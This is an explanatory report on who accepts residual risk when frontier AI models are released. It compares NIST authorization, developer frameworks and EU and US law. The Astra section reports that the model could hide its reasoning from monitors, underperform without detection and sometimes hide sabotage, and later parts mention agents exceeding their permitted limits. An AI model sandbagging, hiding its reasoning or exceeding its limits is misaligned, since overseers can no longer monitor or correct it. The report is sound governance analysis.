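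Suppose a federal health agency wants to offer the public a medicines assistant like the pharmacy chain's. Its staff begin with an authorization package, which has three main parts. The security and privacy plans describe the controls the system should have. The assessment reports record what assessors found when they tested those controls. The plan of action and milestones lists the remaining weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. The assessors found that the system keeps people's chats longer than it needs to, and that some of the supplier's staff can log in with only a password.

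The authorizing official then determines the risk, with advice from the agency's security and privacy officers. NIST tells her to consider possible harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency, so her determination already covers the people whose chats might leak.

Next she chooses a response. The agency can delete old chats tomorrow, which mitigates the first problem. The supplier needs three months to fix its logins, so she must either delay the launch or accept that risk in the meantime.

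If she accepts the risk, she signs an authorization decision document, which records her decision, its terms and conditions, its end date, and any events that would trigger an earlier review. For example, she might authorize the assistant for one year, on condition that the supplier fixes its logins within 90 days, and require a review if any chats leak. She can also refuse, in which case the agency must stop the system if it is already running. An agency that monitors its systems well enough can replace the end date with ongoing authorization, under which the official reviews the risk at set intervals or after specified events.

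NIST allows the official to delegate almost everything to a representative, including preparing the package, questioning the assessors and negotiating with the supplier, but she must make and sign the decision herself. She must be a government employee, so the supplier can't accept the risk for her. If she leaves, her successor either reviews the documents and signs again, taking on the risk, or orders a new authorization.

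None of this guarantees a good decision. The official often runs the programme that wants the system, or controls its budget, and she may sign a thick package after reading only the summary. The package might barely cover wrong doses, because the procedure concerns security and privacy. But if the chats leaked in month five, an investigator could find out who had accepted the risk, what she had known, and whether the supplier had missed its deadline.

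### Risk owners, designated management and duty holders

Outside the US government, ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, recommends that an organisation identify its risk owners, defined in ISO Guide 73 as people or entities with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. ISO 31000 also recommends that decision-makers understand the nature and extent of the risk that remains after treatment, and that the organisation document and monitor it. This is looser than the federal procedure, since an "entity" could be a whole department and nobody has to sign.

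ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is stricter because it requires the organisation to obtain approval from "designated management" for its risk treatment plan and for acceptance of the residual AI risks. An auditor can ask to see that approval. The organisation still chooses which managers to designate and how much risk they may accept, so a certificate shows only that a designated manager approved the risk.

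Industries that use safety cases usually have a duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for keeping the operation safe. Britain, for example, began requiring the operator or owner of each offshore oil installation to write a safety case after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The duty holder must review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and remains responsible for safety even after the regulator has accepted it. The duty holder can't operate without that acceptance, and this is the only practice described here that requires the consent of someone outside the organisation.

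The AI RMF has no equivalent of any of these people. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, but in a large company that could mean a dozen people. For the decision to proceed, the wording in MANAGE 1.1, "a determination is made", does not specify who makes it. An organisation could follow the framework closely and still be unable to identify which executive had accepted a particular risk.

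### Five tests of formal acceptance

These practices suggest five tests of whether an organisation has formally accepted a risk. Neither NIST nor ISO publishes these tests as a set.

1. **A named decision-maker.** People can tell which person, or at least which office, accepted the risk.
2. **A written statement of the remaining risk.** The decision-maker has it before deciding.
3. **Authority to refuse.** The decision-maker can stop the release, and does more than give advice.
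4. **Conditions or an end date.** The acceptance lapses, or goes back for review, at a set time or after a set event.
5. **A record others can review.** Somebody who took no part in the decision can check it later.

The table applies them to the written rules of three developers and includes the federal procedure for comparison. The rules come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), Google's framework (version 3.1), and Anthropic's policy (version 3.4).

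| Test | Federal authorization | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Met: one official, who signs | Mostly met: the chief executive or a designee | Not met: "the appropriate governance function" | Partly met: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve one kind of decision |
| Written statement of remaining risk | Met: the authorization package | Met: the Safeguards Report | Met: a residual risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | Met: the Risk Report |
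| Authority to refuse | Met | Met: leadership decides and the board can reverse it | Met: no external release until the reviewers accept the risk | Met for that one kind of decision |
| Conditions or an end date | Met | Partly met: staff record when the justification might fail, but nothing expires | Partly met: material changes to a safety case go back for review | Partly met: a new report every three to six months |
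| Record others can review | Partly met: auditors can see it, the public usually can't | Partly met: public information, which may be redacted | Barely met: no promise to publish | Mostly met: public reports with redactions |

All three companies do well on the second test, which is closest to what engineers already do. None sets an end date for accepting a risk, although there is a strong case for doing so. If an acceptance lapsed after six months, for example, somebody would have to review the risk, rather than the acceptance continuing until somebody objected.

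### OpenAI's chief executive

Among frontier developers, OpenAI comes closest to naming an authorizing official. Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses each covered deployment and makes a recommendation. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

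The group can only advise, so it can't refuse a release. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group does not have the power to "filibuster". This rule prevents the group from dangerously delaying an urgent repair by not meeting, but OpenAI already has a fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership. The broader rule also lets the chief executive release a model before the group has finished its assessment, even if the launch is the only urgent matter.

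The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. Under Appendix B, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI doesn't need the directors' approval before a launch, and reversing a release later can't undo what has already happened.

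The Frontier Governance Framework adds companies to this structure, but no one new to sign off on the residual risk. In section 6, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The framework refers readers back to Appendix B for more on who governs deployment. Staff must also decide every six months whether to update the reports on the most capable models. They can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month, but these conditions have little to do with whether anyone still accepts the risk.

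Under NIST's rules, a federal authorizing official can delegate the preparation but must sign the acceptance herself, while OpenAI's chief executive can delegate the acceptance too. This would be harmless if OpenAI announced the designee, since the head of an agency also appoints its authorizing officials. If OpenAI doesn't, nobody outside the company can tell who accepted the risk of a given model.

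In November 2026 OpenAI described a newer arrangement that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This extends review to earlier stages, which Appendix B covers less fully, but "may" is weaker than the group's duty to review every covered deployment. OpenAI may have meant the phrase to apply only to the smaller decisions made during training. It could clarify this in the new version of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August.

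### Who accepted the risk of Astra?

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows what the public sees when a developer accepts residual risk. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating and said "we believe" the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI was fairly open about the remaining risk. In its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts that sought help with cyberattacks, leaving other safeguards to stop the other 8.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, warned that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI added that these findings came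 largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

This is a serious written statement of the remaining risk, although it gives no probability. But neither announcement names the person who accepted the risk. Readers can infer from Appendix B that it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, or somebody he had designated. OpenAI also did not announce an end date or say what finding would make it withdraw the model.

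A signed acceptance could have been short. For example, it might have stated that a named executive accepted the risk of reduced monitoring until 1 March 2027, provided that nobody found Astra evading its monitors in ordinary use (the date and condition are invented). The executive would then have had a strong personal reason to ask how anyone would detect such evasion.

OpenAI has since proposed something similar for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, since AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. OpenAI is writing a framework to codify the practice. That framework could require a named executive to accept each case before training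 continues. Without this duty holder, there might be nobody responsible for whether a well-argued case was correct.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The people who assess a risk matter almost as much as the person who accepts it, because a chief executive can't weigh a danger that nobody has reported. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did much of this work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams.

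An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this on 18 August, telling The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now lead the work on separate risks, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

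The change doesn't affect who accepts the risk. Under Appendix B, the old team mostly supplied evidence, the Safety Advisory Group determined whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and leadership made the final decision. The Next Web overstates the team's role when it says the team owned the threshold decision.

The quality of that evidence could still improve or decline. Specialists who work beside the engineers may learn about a problem sooner, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But a specialist on a team with a launch date may find it harder to report bad news. Separate groups may also miss a danger that spans their areas, such as a model that is moderately good at both hacking and evading monitors. Jain and the advisory group are now the main people in a position to notice such combinations.

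Staff turnover is a further worry. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February to run preparedness and moved to work on self-improving AI about five months later. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July, when OpenAI folded safety into its research organisation. In May, the company's Frontier Governance Framework still listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to it. NIST's rule that a new official must review and re-sign an old acceptance is designed for this kind of turnover. If OpenAI applied such a rule to assessors as well, Jain would have had to review her predecessor's judgements and say which she still agreed with.

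### Google's "appropriate governance function"

Google requires "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether to accept residual risk, but does not say who that is. It uses the same term for whoever reviews safety cases and grants exemptions for small test releases.

In the framework's governance section, Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. It names no committee, office or executive. Version 2, from February 2025, did give examples of bodies that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

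With only a general phrase to go on, outsiders wouldn't know whether a panel of safety researchers or a product executive had accepted the risk of a release that caused serious harm. The phrase does save Google from rewriting its framework whenever it reorganises, and the right reviewers may differ between a cyberattack risk and a biological one. But Google reviews the document at least once a year anyway, and could publish a short list of which body decides what.

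Google may have a clear internal record of which office accepts the residual risk. If so, it could easily name that office publicly, and employees and journalists would then know whom to ask.

### Anthropic's board and Trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic isn't known to have changed who makes ordinary decisions since then. But under version 3.4, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

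Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust's trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. So when competitive pressure is strongest, a release needs the consent of people who will not profit from it. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and they advise leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

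The Trust's other powers are less direct. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, under Anthropic's share prospectus, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the trustees disagreed with an ordinary release, they could advise against it. If that failed, they could replace directors, but this would probably take longer than the release.

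The special rule also depends on how Anthropic describes its reasoning. If the company justified a release mainly by its benefits and mentioned rivals only in passing, the decision might not "rely heavily" on marginal risk, and the trustees would have no vote. A simpler rule would require their approval for every model above a certain level of danger, whatever the company's argument.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

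Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) has one of the more complete procedures. In their recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, staff argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision, and must also satisfy themselves that staff have made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This duty is valuable because it stops an officer from blaming a weak test afterwards. Allowing delegates to decide has the same weakness as OpenAI's use of a designee.

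The February 2025 version of Meta's framework had "a leadership team" decide whether to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The team clearly had authority to refuse a release, but Meta did not identify its members then and isn't known to have done so since.

xAI uses the language of ISO 31000. Its August 2025 framework provides for risk owners, with separate ones for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their task is to mitigate these risks, though, and a person whose job is to reduce a risk doesn't necessarily have the authority to accept what is left or to stop a launch. If the weapons owner at xAI thought the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagreed, the title alone wouldn't settle who prevailed.

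### Can outsiders check the decision?

The fifth test matters most when the results of the first four are poor, because a later reviewer may be the only person able to discover this. Anthropic's public Risk Reports make later review easier than usual. According to thezvi, METR questioned the company's method in October 2026 but still agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who can judge the method separately from the conclusion has seen enough of the reasoning to be useful.

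OpenAI's new outside assessors should see much more than the public does, but on restrictive terms. Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

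A tighter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This is a reasonable protection against gossip about a model's behaviour, which Apollo can test for itself, but it is a bigger obstacle to reporting on decisions. If an engineer told Apollo that leadership had released a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, no experiment on the model could confirm it. Unless Apollo found a document, OpenAI would decide whether the public heard about it.

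Access to employees is also limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

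Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and this is clearly less. It is still more than a redacted summary, and the assessors may learn a lot about the models. But a federal auditor can find out who accepted a risk by reading the signed decision, while Apollo might have to infer it from interviews it can't freely quote.

### The people exposed to the risk do not decide

A more basic objection is that even if a developer met all five tests, its executives would still profit from a release whose worst harm would fall on people who have no say in it.

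Part of the problem is incentives. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage to the world is $10 billion, five times what the company would earn. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Its shareholders can therefore expect to gain from the release, even if the courts would make the company pay everything it had. A well-meaning executive could make the wrong decision by carefully calculating the company's interests.

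This objection also partly applies to the federal procedure. An authorizing official also accepts risks on behalf of the public and usually wants her programme to go ahead. However, she won't get rich from the launch, and she works for a government that voters can remove.

Developers' expertise is a strong reason for them to assess the risk, but a much weaker one for them to accept it. They built the model, ran the tests and know where the safeguards are weak. But whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is worth faster medical research is partly a question about values, on which engineers have no special authority. In the British offshore industry, the operator writes the safety case and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Outsiders could do at least part of the regulator's job for AI, although developers can argue that nobody else has the expertise. METR, with special access,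 was able to conclude that a section of Anthropic's first Risk Report did not support its rating. A regulator would still need skilled staff and might depend on the developer's evidence.

A company could need outside consent to begin a release but keep the power to halt one at once. Waiting for consent could hold up a model that helps defenders repair their software, or let a less careful rival take the lead. Both are real drawbacks, and they favour letting companies approve their own releases. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. An outside reviewer could have worked through the evidence during that time, perhaps without delaying the launch any further.

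Liability gives companies some reason to avoid harming strangers. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court may reject these allegations. If such suits succeed, they should make companies more careful about incidents they can afford to pay for. They work less well for the largest disasters, as the $1 trillion example shows, and they come only after people have been harmed.

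Boards give the public some protection. OpenAI's directors can reverse a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason, according to NDTV Profit. Board oversight is better than leaving everything to an executive whose fortune depends on the launch. But directors rely heavily on what management tells them, and OpenAI's directors can let a release go ahead by doing nothing.

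Anthropic has the best arrangement of these companies for accepting residual risk, because its trustees hold no shares and the company needs their consent for one kind of decision. But the trustees don't represent the people at risk, who didn't choose them and can't remove them. A trustee with no financial stake may be impartial between the company and the public, yet still accept far more risk than the public would. This is a good reason to give the final decision on the most dangerous models to a body that answers to voters. OpenAI and Google could adopt Anthropic's consent rule without waiting for a law, and all three companies could extend it to every model that reaches their highest thresholds.

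## What does the law require before residual risk is accepted?

None of the main frontier AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get regulatory approval before releasing a model. The EU expects the developer to determine that the residual risk is acceptable and to explain its reasons to a regulator. US state laws mostly require a developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

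Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that come with the most advanced abilities. It doesn't specify how low the remaining risk must be. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, provides a test of acceptability. Companies can follow its safety and security chapter to show that they comply with Article 55, but doing so is not conclusive proof of compliance.

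### From risk tiers to a decision

A company that signs the Code first writes a safety framework, which it must finish at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. In the framework, it divides each systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the current model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

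Four risks need tiers in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The last of these fits poorly with OpenAI's approach to manipulation, which relies mainly on monitoring after release.

Suppose a developer decides that a model enters its second tier for biological weapons when novices using it can complete 30 per cent of the steps in a planning exercise. Its new model scores 27 per cent. But the Code requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that somebody might get around. If users later achieved five percentage points more than past tests had indicated, the developer should treat this model as having reached the second tier. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code sets no minimum size.

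The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be in words, such as "moderate", which is one of the Code's examples. Signing the Code therefore doesn't require Anthropic to put a number on "very low".

The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing the risk estimates with criteria set in advance. The developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and meanwhile withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. This rule covers development and use as well as release, whereas Google's own condition for misuse applies only to external release.

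In NIST's terms, the Code allows a developer to mitigate a risk, avoid it, or accept it once it is low enough. The Code does not list transferring the risk as a response.

Developers write the criteria they have to meet, which is a weakness. A company could decide that a one-in-100 yearly chance of a catastrophe was acceptable and then truthfully report that its model passed. But it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and its framework must be at least state of the art. The AI Office could object to a lax standard even if the company had followed it.

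### What the Model Report must justify

Before release, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, a compliance document, follows this wording closely.

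The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. This is close to comparing residual risk with inherent risk, which is not part of MANAGE 1.4.

The company must also tell the AI Office which attackers its security should stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. These are almost the same attackers as at RAND's level 3. Google has signed the Code, yet its framework recommends only level 2+ for three of its five critical capability levels. OpenAI's framework doesn't publicly name any attackers, but as a signatory the company must name some to the AI Office.

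If a new jailbreak undermines the justification for accepting the risk, the developer must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" and repeat the full assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. By signing, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all committed to a general rule on withdrawal that their own frameworks lack. But acceptance does not lapse automatically when the jailbreak appears, and a reasonable time could mean two days or two months.

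Like OpenAI's framework, the Code calls for reports on the most capable models to be updated every six months, with some exceptions. A thorough update should reveal any argument in the report that no longer holds.

The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. In both cases the office can read the company's argument, but its approval isn't required. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

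### Who must take responsibility

The Code requires companies to divide responsibility for risk. A company can do this by giving a board committee oversight and making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and must not run research or products. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

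Separating the risk officer from the product business is a real protection, but the Code doesn't specify which of these people accepts the residual risk. A Model Report becomes final once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the company still decides who accepts the risk.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory does not need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risks concerned.

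The reference model must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. It also must not score higher on relevant tests, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, or have any other known differences that would materially raise it.

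This is stricter than the marginal reasoning in the developers' frameworks because a company could not simply point to a careless competitor. To use a rival's model as the reference, it would need all the information required for a full assessment of that model, including the weights.

The rule still has two weaknesses. Some older models count as safe references without having gone through the full process, and a developer might compare each model with the one before it. If each of ten models were 2 per cent riskier than the last, each increase would look small, but the tenth model would be about 22 per cent riskier than the original. The AI Office should ask for comparisons with the earliest model in the series.

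The Code does use marginal reasoning for security. It exempts a model from all its security measures if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption is easier to defend because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not listed. It had declined to sign in 2025, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Seven of the twelve companies that METR counted as having frontier frameworks have therefore signed the safety and security chapter.

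The chapter is less widely relevant than the list makes it look. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough to need it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it can use another method. The European Commission said its enforcement for companies that signed the Code would focus on whether they follow it. It would instead have to examine whatever alternative Meta offered. METR (2025) published a free template to help companies write a suitable framework. The template is based largely on the Code and includes a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable.

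The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office soon used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes one set of requests on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another on copyright and training data,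 which went to more than 30 companies. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

In September, after several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits, a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a Heise report, adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

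These questions could lead the Commission to examine whether a developer was right to call its risks acceptable. No fine or forced withdrawal under Article 55 was known by early December 2026. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims. Without that ability, the AI Office would have to judge a company's justification mainly on evidence the company had chosen.

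### Article 9 and high-risk systems

Another rule in the AI Act, Article 9, mentions residual risk directly. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process. The residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give the system's users the information they need. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who makes the judgement.

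High-risk systems include certain tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products. As Dhiman explains, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Article 9 therefore doesn't apply to a frontier model on its own, and the Act regulates these models separately.

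A software company that builds a tool on a frontier model to rank job applicants must judge the risk of unfair rejections under Article 9. It doesn't have to judge whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, because that has nothing to do with hiring. The model's developer must deal with that risk under Article 55. This division makes sense, but oddly, the binding text requires an acceptable residual risk for the hiring tool, while for the weapons risk the word "acceptable" appears only in a voluntary code.

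Article 9 also doesn't apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, regulates developers of frontier models directly. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Certain developers must publish a frontier framework, publish a report before they make a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

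Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must have a framework. They must explain how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, and review whether those safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident, much the same as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

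SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but doesn't say how much residual risk is acceptable or who must accept it. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until a red team has failed to break its safeguards for 500 hours, and another promises only that its executives will consider the red team's results. If both release after 400 hours, only the first has broken the law. The law thus gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises.

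The law does offer some protection against this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop the 500-hour rule. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company called a risk "very low" when its own experts had concluded it was high, the state might have a case even though the rating contained no number.

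A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the governor signed SB 53, called the bill a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The criticism is fair, since the law requires no outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

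New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Its penalties for repeated violations are higher than SB 53's, but it too lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable and who makes that decision.

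The abandoned prohibition would have been vague, because it left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. But courts apply similar standards to careless drivers and manufacturers, and a developer could not have met this one merely by following its own weak framework.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, which could address part of ARI's objection. An auditor could easily check whether a developer held the meetings and ran the tests it promised, but would need a standard for acceptable risk to judge whether the remaining risk was low enough. It is unclear whether the Illinois audits will include that judgment or require a named person to accept the risk.

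NIST has only an indirect role in these laws. According to CalMatters, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The AI RMF is an obvious candidate, but that wording doesn't name it or require a developer to carry out MANAGE 1.3 or 1.4. New York's amended law takes a similar approach, and it is unclear whether Illinois's auditors will use any NIST standard. The EU Code names RAND's report on model weights, but not the AI RMF.

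### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a voluntary federal accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

The board committee could improve on current arrangements if it had to approve the residual risk before each release. It would add little at OpenAI if it only received reports, because a board committee already oversees safety there. The external auditor would be most useful if it had a fixed standard to apply and were allowed to publish the result.

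Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. It is unclear whether that body will check the companies' promises. OpenAI's new outside evaluators mainly study its models, but an auditor under the accord would also need to examine how the company's leaders decide that a risk is acceptable.

### Legal duties compared with MANAGE 1.3 and 1.4

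| Rule | Legal force | Response to the risk (compare MANAGE 1.3) | Record of what remains (compare MANAGE 1.4) | Must the remaining risk be acceptable? | Who accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary | Plan and document a response to each high-priority risk | Document it for downstream acquirers and end users | Yes, within the organisation's own tolerance (MEASURE 2.6) | Executive leadership, with no named person |
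| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the binding Article 55 | Add safeguards, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model | Model Report for the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Yes, by criteria the developer sets and justifies | Whoever the developer's procedures specify |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems only | Eliminate or reduce risks where feasible, then control the rest | Technical documentation, and information for those who use the system | Yes, for each hazard and overall | Not specified |
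| California, SB 53 | Binding | Follow the developer's own framework | Public summaries of risk assessments, and reports to the state on internal use | No | Not specified |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Follow the developer's own framework | Public disclosures similar to California's | No | Not specified |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Unclear | Annual audits | Unclear | Unclear |
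| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | External auditor | No known limit | Unclear, though there is a board committee |

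## What happened when models outran the written safeguards?

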